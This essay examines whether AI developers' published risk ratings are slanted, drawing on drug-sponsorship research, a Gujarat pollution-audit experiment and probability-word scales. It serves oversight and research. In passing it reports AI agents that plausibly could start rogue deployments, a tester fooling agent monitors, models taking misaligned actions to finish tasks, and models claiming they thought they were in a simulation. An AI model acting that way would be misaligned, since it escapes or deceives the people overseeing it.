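Equally strong good and bad news should move an honest estimate by the same factor in opposite directions. Suppose a researcher puts a risk at 1 in 1,000, and one finding should double that estimate and the next should halve it. The estimate should end at 1 in 1,000 again. A researcher who gives the bad finding only half its proper weight would multiply by about 1.4 instead of 2, and end at roughly 1 in 1,400. After ten such pairs of findings, the estimate would be about 1 in 32,000, even though each pair should have left it unchanged.

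If all these figures counted as "very low", nobody could detect that drift from a company's ratings. To make it visible, developers would have to publish numbers, or at least say how much each finding changed their minds.

Anthropic's misalignment ratings have only stayed level or become more worrying, so the company doesn't seem to be ignoring bad news. But its models were becoming much more capable during that time, and an unbiased author might have raised the ratings faster. In its April report, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but still rated it riskier than earlier ones. Anthropic also disclosed there that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but wrote that this didn't imply "a significantly elevated risk". It discounted both the good news and the bad, and outsiders can't tell whether it discounted them equally.

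It is easier to see which findings a company chooses to check. Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers to its February survey, and in July it was slow to test its models' claims that they had thought they were in a simulation. Both choices favour reassuring conclusions, but the search of 481 million transcripts does the opposite, since its main purpose was to find more bad news.

A developer could avoid the bias from selective checking by deciding in advance to investigate every alarming result and an equal number of reassuring ones chosen at random.

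### Headlines and body text

Outsiders can already compare headings with body text, because most of the text is public. In its August report, Anthropic calls safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe in the heading of Claim 5, but only "somewhat likely" in one of the four supporting claims, which covers use by outside customers. A reader who saw only the main heading would miss this weaker claim, though it may deserve little weight because Anthropic also thought catastrophe was less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company.

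For the overall rating, the difference goes the other way. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" for the headline. A company trying to reassure people would have put the more reassuring wording in the headline, because far more people read that than the subclaims. The choice is therefore evidence against slant, even if Anthropic chose the higher rating partly as a safety margin.

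The February report does worse, because its headline claim about automated research was more confident than METR thought the published argument justified. But Anthropic had some better evidence that it hadn't published, so such excess confidence can come from poor explanation as well as from a wish to reassure.

A few examples chosen by critics can't show how often this happens. Someone would need to take a large set of system cards, remove the developers' names, and have one group of people rate the headlines and another rate the bodies. Medical researchers have done something similar with studies of drugs and devices.

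### What happens when a drug company pays

The best summary of this research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors, and it combines their figures where possible.

| Outcome | Rate in industry studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
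|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results and 60 had favourable conclusions, these ratios would imply about 76 favourable results and 80 favourable conclusions per 100 industry studies. Most of the extra favourable conclusions could therefore follow from better results. Those results may be biased too, but they may also be better because companies sponsor trials of products that are more likely to work.

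Whether a study's conclusions match its results bears more directly on wording. If conclusions agreed with results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 industry studies. This finding rests on only six papers, and the confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality and the evidence on whether products worked as moderate quality.

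Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Industry studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reviewer looking only for poor methods would have found little wrong with them.

The pattern in results seems to have continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. These trials were among the most cited, so the percentages may be lower in medicine as a whole.

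### Two closer looks at spin

A favourable conclusion is most suspicious when the results don't support it. Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007), in *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, looked for such cases among 124 meta-analyses (analyses that combine the results of several studies) of blood-pressure drugs. Of the 49 with financial ties to a single drug company, 27 (55%) had favourable results but 45 (92%) had favourable conclusions, so at least 18 reached favourable conclusions without favourable results. In meta-analyses with non-profit funding, the conclusions matched the results much better.

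Ties to one company made no significant difference to the results, but they multiplied the odds of a favourable conclusion by about five after adjustment for the quality of the work. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 17, so the effect was probably real but its size is very uncertain.

The study has a weakness that matters for any attempt to replicate it. One researcher, who knew about the financial ties and expected them to matter, coded all 124 papers. A second, who didn't know about the ties, coded 24 of them, and the two agreed only moderately on which conclusions were favourable (0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), a published response, objects that this leaves clear room for bias. The objection is fair, but coding errors alone could produce a gap between 55% and 92%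 only if they were large and mostly in one direction.

Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, came closer to giving the same evidence to different authors. They matched Cochrane reviews, which are barred from taking industry money, with other reviews of the same two drugs for the same disease, published within about two years. Of the eight matched reviews with industry support, seven reached a conclusion, and all seven recommended the new drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated effects were similar on average.

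In one pair, both reviews compared enoxaparin with an older blood thinner, using the same two trials with 7,081 patients. The Cochrane review noted that the older drug was cheaper and called for trials with longer follow-up. The industry-supported review cited a study suggesting that enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care.

Authors can also disagree about the same trials when no company is paying them. Jørgensen and colleagues found two reviews of stroke prevention, neither with industry support, that covered the same trials but strongly recommended different drugs because their authors weighed benefits and harms differently. One disagreement between a developer and an outsider is therefore poor evidence of slant, and a consistent direction across many disagreements would be much better evidence.

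The sample was small, and the researchers belonged to a Cochrane centre. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, a broader follow-up with looser matching, found unreserved recommendations in 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses and 22% of the others. This difference could have been due to chance.

### How far this applies to AI

The lesson that carries over best from Yank and colleagues' study is where to look for the effect of incentives. The companies' influence appeared in the conclusions even though the results were no more favourable. Someone who reran a developer's tests and got the same numbers could therefore miss the same kind of slant in the developer's summary of them.

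The size of the effect in drug research can't be applied to AI, because AI researchers have no agreed standard for a favourable result. Yank and colleagues could call a result favourable if it was statistically significant in the drug's favour. A model that sabotages none of 200 simulated jobs has done well on those jobs, but two honest people could draw very different conclusions about the risk of catastrophe.

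The medical evidence is also weakest on the kind of question that AI developers are answering. Saying that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is more like saying that a drug has few side effects than saying that the drug works. Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on harms, and their estimate is compatible with industry studies reporting favourable results from two-thirds as often to nearly three times as often as other studies.

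The problem can extend to harms. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a 2001 meta-analysis, supported by the drug company Merck, that found no increased risk of arterial blood clots from Merck's painkiller rofecoxib. An analysis without industry support did find an increased risk, which was apparent in publications that the Merck-supported authors could have used. Rofecoxib was withdrawn in 2004 because of clots. But this is a single notorious drug, so it can't be used to estimate a general rate.

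Medicine also has a comparison group, because independent authors can often read the same published trials as a company's authors. In AI, outsiders usually need the developer's permission to see its most important evidence, and nearly every published rating of a commercial model's overall risk starts with the company that sells it. A more direct way to measure the effect of money would be to run experiments that change who pays the auditors, as researchers in other fields have done.

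Sample size is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 60% and 80%, a study would need roughly 80 conclusions from developers and 80 from independent authors. Developers publish enough system cards to supply their 80 within a few years. METR's five reviews of Anthropic would supply only a small part of the independent group, and METR had read Anthropic's own conclusion before giving each of its own.

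## Would independent authors write different conclusions?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

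"Not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly two" both fit 1.97, but only the first might lead a reader to picture 1.3. Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling, so the company wrote about whether it had reached that threshold. METR had no threshold to meet and cared more about how close Anthropic was to a doubling. In its five reviews, METR similarly accepted Anthropic's ratings but was less confident in the arguments for them. An independent author might therefore often choose the same rating as the developer but describe the uncertainty differently.

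### Who chooses, who pays and who can delete

An author can be independent in some ways and not in others. Someone who doesn't work for a developer may still need its permission to see the evidence or to publish.

Anthropic has used several kinds of reviewer. Bowman and colleagues released an internal review by the company's stress-testing staff with the 2025 pilot report, and the August 2026 report includes a review by Claude itself. METR has reviewed Anthropic's texts and also written its own assessments, including *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

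| Author | Who chose the author | Who paid | Who controlled access | What a developer could remove or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stress-testing staff | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anything |
| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anything |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's text | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic | Non-public details, and in at least two cases the whole review |
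| METR, Frontier Risk Report | METR, with each company's consent | METR's donors | Each company | Non-public details, and a company could withdraw unannounced |
| METR, acceleration study | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic | Non-public details |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | Developers, for unreleased models | Whatever the institute has agreed to |

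Internal staff know which colleagues to ask and which documents exist. They also have to keep working with the people they criticise, and they depend on the company for their pay.

Claude can read far more than a human reviewer in the same time. But Anthropic trained it, and the report is partly about whether models like Claude can be trusted. An aligned model would probably approve a sound report, and a misaligned one would have a reason to approve almost any report, so Claude's approval is weak evidence. Its criticisms are more useful, because readers can check them without trusting Claude.

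A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, though ministers may want AI companies to invest in the country. METR lists the UK institute as a partner, so the institute isn't entirely separate from the other outside reviewers.

Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). A developer can't refuse a compulsory audit, but it may still have a lot of influence over an auditor it chooses and pays.

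### The same months, a different question

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR chose its own question for the Frontier Risk Report, which covers February 16 to March 16, and its conclusion there sounds much more worrying. METR found that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

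The two conclusions are compatible. METR also found that the agents couldn't make such a deployment highly robust, so a company that looked for one could probably have shut it down before it caused a catastrophe. The reports also covered different models. Still, about nearly the same weeks, METR wrote a reassuring sentence when judging Anthropic's text and an alarming one when writing its own.

An author who chooses the question can more easily tell readers about a danger that falls short of catastrophe than a reviewer who has to agree or disagree with a rating of "very low". METR also assessed companies rather than single models, and forecast that rogue deployments could become much more robust within months. A developer could have written all of this itself, but it had little reason to.

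### How METR's terms changed

METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the 2025 pilot report and found them small and reasonable. It considered what kind of material was removed, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models.

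Some of METR's own evidence stayed private. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

Marking redactions only shows readers where text was removed from a report. Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring data that it only summarised. METR (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on, and didn't review whether leaving the data out was appropriate. A company can therefore avoid visible redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the report from the start.

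Anthropic's right to veto some reviews could affect them even if the company never used it, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to stay within what the company will tolerate. But the October 2026 review was harsh, and a reviewer who was mostly worried about a veto would probably have been kinder.

The four companies that took part in the Frontier Risk Report couldn't veto it, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without the public finding out. If six companies had joined and two had left after seeing unflattering findings, readers would have seen the same list of four.

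The companies could also redact or anonymise private details, and METR noted these changes only when it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that companies removed some interesting supporting evidence without any note in the text.

Under its policy of October 14, 2026, METR may disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on what was removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the next day, reports that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. A Japanese news report, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026), adds that Anthropic provided company hardware and a workspace and had no veto over the published risk analysis.

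### What readers must take on trust

The acceleration study came out under the new policy. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

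METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a good safety reason, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger. But a company would also want to withhold such information for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

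METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they have to trust METR's descriptions, and METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. They also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of its data.

Above all, readers have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The published figures also support a range of conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main benchmark analysis found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, but that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Readers who see only these numbers might choose a lower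 figure than METR's "around twice", and they can't check whether the private evidence would change their minds.

METR's study is therefore more useful to readers who trust METR. Relying on METR is still better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR doesn't sell the models. But an outside author shifts much of the required trust from the developer to the evaluator, and readers need less trust overall only if the evidence is published.

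### What happened when auditors stopped working for polluters

Researchers have tested whether different incentives produce different reports, though not in AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid.

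Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though they had to requalify every two years, they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports.

The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

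- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within about two weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The colleges also checked some plants under the old rules, which the auditors didn't expect. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59%. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

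Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. They almost disappeared for air pollution and fell by about 60% for water pollution. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

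About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, made most of the reductions.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that a fixed fee without repeat measurements would leave auditors free to take bribes, and that repeat measurements alone would be a weak incentive while plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

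### How much of this would work for AI?

METR's reviews already have one of the four features, since the developer doesn't pay a fee. But nobody assigns METR at random, routinely repeats its work or pays it more for accurate findings. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while Anthropic names only METR, SecureBio and Accenture as current evaluators.

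A more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again two weeks later. Repeat checks can only cover the facts behind a safety conclusion, such as test results and whether the safeguards work. One METR researcher did something like this by spending weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the monitors that watch its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught the plan almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes, so a current model would find it much harder to get past them.

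Any resemblance between Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and the auditors' readings just below the limit is weak evidence, because some plants really were just below it. Duflo and colleagues could show that auditors were inventing figures because they had hundreds of readings and a second measurement of each. Anthropic also gave METR the data that showed how close it was to two, which a company inventing its figures would be unlikely to do.

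### Ratings that the borrower pays for

The credit-rating industry still uses the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and it can switch to another agency.

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods alone don't easily explain this pattern.

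Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, is more encouraging about internal reviewers. It compared two teams at one rating agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. The surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that a developer's own staff might also write more accurate conclusions if their work didn't depend on a release going ahead. Readers would benefit only if the company published those conclusions separately, as Anthropic did with its stress-testing review in 2025.

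Charging readers would be a hard way to fund conclusions about AI safety. Investors will pay for a rating they see before others do, but a safety conclusion should be public, and few people will pay for something they can read for free. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that somebody else controls. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept such a levy.

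### Would outsiders write worse conclusions?

Developers can reasonably object that two or three outsiders can't learn in eleven weeks everything that a company's staff know. But this objection is weaker when the company cooperates. In the pilot review, METR found few places where a little more information could have changed its opinion significantly. Employee-like access should help further, but it also makes evaluators less independent. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work in its offices, on its computers and with free use of its models will find it hard to avoid operational dependence completely.

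Outsiders also depend on continued access, and METR acknowledges that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and let companies withdraw unannounced, partly because it needs good working relationships with them. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices may have made the companies look slightly better than they would have in a report by someone with no access to lose.

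## Would a fixed vocabulary of risk words help?

An independent author still has to choose words, and readers may still misunderstand them. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR used both "low" and "very low" for the same judgement. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have struggled with this problem for decades, and their main remedy has been to attach a range of probabilities to each word.

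### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA sat on the board that had worked on the estimate. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls a State Department official asking what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the phrase, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

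Kent and his colleague Max Foster first listed eleven phrases and tried to give each one a number, but found the distinctions too fine for the evidence they had. They then started from the numbers and settled on five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

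The agencies never adopted the table. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought a writer on such subjects could convey only a general impression. Kent also saw that nobody could enforce a vocabulary on the director of the CIA, who could rewrite a sentence at the final meeting. Anthropic's procedure has the same weakness, because the chief executive approves the text last.

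Kent also noticed a problem with doubled hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Kent thought writers almost never intended this, and would have ruled that only "likely" expressed the odds. Company lawyers have a reason to keep "we believe", because under *Omnicare* it can decide whether a false statement makes the company liable. A vocabulary for AI developers would need Kent's rule, so that lawyers could keep "we believe" without changing the estimate.

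### The scales in use today

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to use a scale of seven likelihood terms, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has a different seven-term scale, set out by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The terms in the lower half of each scale matter most for AI risk.

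| Term | Kent | Directive 203 | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest term, if different | None | 1–5% ("almost no chance") | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

The climate panel's ranges overlap. An author who estimates a risk at 2% can truthfully call it "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and a reader who sees "unlikely" can't tell whether the estimate was 2% or 30%. Directive 203's ranges meet only at their edges, so a writer who wants to hide something has less room to do it.

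Both systems treat confidence separately from likelihood. Under Directive 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and they must explain the basis for their confidence. Agencies had often omitted this explanation. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it.

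In August 2026, Anthropic seemed to use "low" to describe both the size of the risk and its own reduced confidence. The rule would have prevented this.

The climate panel's rules are stricter about when authors can give a likelihood for an event. They should normally do so only if their confidence is at least high, on a scale from "very low" to "very high" that reflects the evidence and how much experts agree. If they don't understand well what drives the outcome, or can't measure it, they should describe only the evidence and the agreement, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement".

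Anthropic said in the pilot report that it didn't understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a probability. Under the climate panel's rules, it might not have been allowed to use any likelihood word. "Limited evidence, high agreement that the risk is small" would have been clumsier than "very low but not negligible", but readers would have learned more from it about the basis for the company's conclusion.

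Both systems are harder to use than they look. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the climate scale inconsistently and that the distinctions between its parts remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "high confidence" after a general statement can amount to "we think that". An intelligence practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief finds Directive 203's scale cumbersome and thinks analysts seldom use it, partly because they do much of their best work in quick emails and phone calls. That reason doesn't apply to AI developers, who spend months on a risk report.

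### No word for one in ten thousand

Neither scale was designed for very small risks of enormous harm. Directive 203 has no term for anything below 1%. On the climate scale, 1 in 200 and 1 in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely", though a government might ban a product with a 1 in 200 risk of causing a catastrophe and accept one with a 1 in a million risk.

In aircraft certification, "extremely improbable" means roughly one failure in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can defend such figures because they have measured how often individual parts fail and know a good deal about how failures combine. AI developers have no comparable measurements of misalignment, or comparable knowledge of how its causes combine.

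Developers could still use a coarser scale, with one term for each factor of ten, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A developer that couldn't choose between neighbouring terms could name several. "Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000" is more precise than "very low", which has no limits, even though the range sounds embarrassingly vague.

The scale would also have to specify the event and the period, because a developer could make the same danger sound smaller by choosing a shorter period. Directive 203 calls for analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome.

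### How readers understand the words

Official definitions don't help readers who never see them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries eight sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had meant. On the IPCC's scale, "very likely" means at least 90%, but the vast majority took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

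FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people interpreted the terms as the panel intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. Adding numbers doubled the success rate for the most extreme terms. People generally read the words as closer to 50% than the panel meant, so they overestimated the small probabilities. If they read AI risk reports the same way, "very unlikely" would worry them more than its author intended. That should make developers more willing to print numbers, if they expect readers to believe them.

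*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested where the numbers should go. The 924 participants read text containing Directive 203's terms in one of four formats: with the range in brackets after each term, with a full table they could click to open, with a range that appeared when they hovered over the term, or with no numbers. Only the brackets helped substantially. On average, 66% of interpretations in that group matched the directive, compared with 32% in the group without numbers. A developer that defined "very low" in an appendix would therefore have done little for most readers, and even with numbers beside every term, about a third of interpretations did not match the directive.

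People also interpret risk words differently depending on how serious the outcome is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor was talking about deafness than about insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that patients expect doctors to soften bad news and adjust for it. Customers may adjust for a company's softening in the same way, but only if they suspect it.

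People also read the same word as a lower probability when the event is rarer. An AI catastrophe would be extremely serious, which would raise the probability readers infer, but also unprecedented, which would lower it. Experiments on deafness can't show which effect would be stronger. Printing a number would limit both.

Two phrases can also convey nearly the same probability and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 people read that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it.

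| What readers did | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability they inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why it would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues | 48% | 22% |

"Unlikely" suggested a slightly higher probability, yet it made nearly everyone think about why the event wouldn't happen. This can affect what people do. In a computer game that Juanchich and colleagues describe, players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less willing to evacuate than those who read that it had "a small probability". Numbers, like "a small probability", drew attention to the event.

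"Very low but not negligible" may therefore be a better phrase than its critics admit. The first half probably makes readers think of reasons not to worry, and the second half reminds them of the danger. A company that wrote only "very low" would be giving much the same estimate, but readers might prepare less.

Developers' interests may favour words over numbers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who had given an event a low probability kept more credibility if they had used a number and the event happened, or if they had used words and it didn't. A developer that calls catastrophe very unlikely will nearly always see no catastrophe, at least for as long as its reputation matters to it.

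AI models now read system cards too, because customers can ask them to summarise long ones, and developers may also use models to draft the cards. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found that 19 models ranked probability words in the same order as people do but gave "unlikely" a somewhat higher probability. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between models and people, but it tested how models used the words while answering questions.

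A fixed list of terms didn't solve the problem for models either. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose from the climate panel's seven terms. The models were usually consistent in their choices, but they didn't reliably pick stronger words for higher probabilities, and they did considerably worse at describing how certain a prediction was. Most of the nine were small, and all were older than today's best models, so current ones may do better. A developer that lets a model choose risk words should still check them against the numbers.

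### What two "unlikelies" come to

Suppose a developer concludes that dangerous misalignment is "very unlikely" and that its safeguards are "unlikely" to fail if such misalignment exists. Anthropic used similar words in August for unknown, widespread misalignment. It has adopted none of these scales, so the following figures are an illustration, not an estimate of its risk.

Directive 203 defines "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "unlikely" as 20–45%. The chance of a "very unlikely" event and an "unlikely" event both happening ranges from 1% (5% of 20%) to 9% (20% of 45%).

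| Scale | Dangerous misalignment exists | Safeguards then fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | 5–20% | 20–45% | 1–9% |
| Climate panel | 0–10% | 0–33% | 0–3.3% |
| Kent | 2–12% | 20–40% | 0.4–4.8% |

An intelligence analyst could defend calling a 1–9% chance "very low", because in Directive 203's terms it runs from "almost no chance" into "very unlikely". But if the outcome were a global catastrophe, even 1% would be far more risk than people accept from aircraft or power stations. The words sound reassuring partly because people mostly use them about ordinary events, such as rain.

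The product may also overstate the probability of catastrophe, because a misaligned model that got past the safeguards might lack the ability or opportunity to do much harm. The estimate for safeguards has to assume that the model is misaligned, since the two risks aren't independent.

The example also shows that words get vaguer when an argument has several steps. The top of Directive 203's "very unlikely" range is four times the bottom, and the top of its "unlikely" range is 2.25 times the bottom, so the top of the combined range is nine times the bottom. If the developer added a third condition and called that "very unlikely" too, the combined range would be 0.05% to 1.8%, a factor of 36. Anthropic's argument in August had eight claims. Developers should therefore use rough numbers in the working and convert the result to a word from the fixed vocabulary only in the final sentence.

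### A slanted author can still choose the kinder word

An author using a fixed scale still decides which range a risk falls in. Someone who thinks a risk is about 6% should write "very unlikely" under Directive 203. If the company would prefer "almost no chance", the author only needs a reason to estimate 4% instead, and there are many places in an argument about misalignment to find one. Sharp boundaries may even encourage this, as the legal limit did in Gujarat, where the auditors' readings clustered just below it.

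Nor, if Crawford and Sobel's model is right, can a rule book make seven words informative when the author's slant is too large.

A scale makes some misstatements easier to expose, because a company whose private estimate was above the scale's limit for "very low" can't claim afterwards that the phrase covered it. But lawyers may resist the scale for that reason, so developers are unlikely to adopt one with precise limits unless a regulator or their customers insist.

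### Catastrophes are too rare to test the words

Weather forecasters learn how reliable their risk words are by seeing whether it rains. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. AI developers get almost no such feedback about catastrophes.

Suppose a developer publishes 24 risk reports, which would take Anthropic six to twelve years at its present pace. If the true risk of a catastrophe in each reporting period is 5%, the chance of no catastrophe in all 24 periods is 0.95^24, or 29%. If the risk is 1%, the chance is 79%.

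A developer that called a 5% risk "very low" every period would still have a fair chance of getting through 24 periods without a catastrophe. After those 24 periods, a reader who had first thought 5% and 1% equally plausible would be only 73% sure that the risk was 1%. Only a catastrophe would give readers decisive evidence against "very low".

### Smaller claims that outsiders could score

Developers could instead attach probabilities to the smaller claims that support their conclusions, and let outsiders check those claims within months. The claims below are invented and use Directive 203's probability ranges.

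| Claim in the risk report | Who would check it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tester with staff access is unlikely (20–45%) to get an AI agent past our monitors | The tester | A few weeks |
| A second search of our test records is very unlikely (5–20%) to find a break-in that the first one missed | Outside reviewers | One or two months |
| There is almost no chance (1–5%) that any group of users has been missing our weapons filters | An auditor with access to the logs | A few weeks |
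| Outside testers are unlikely (20–45%) to find serious misbehaviour that our own tests missed | Testers of the released model | Three to six months |

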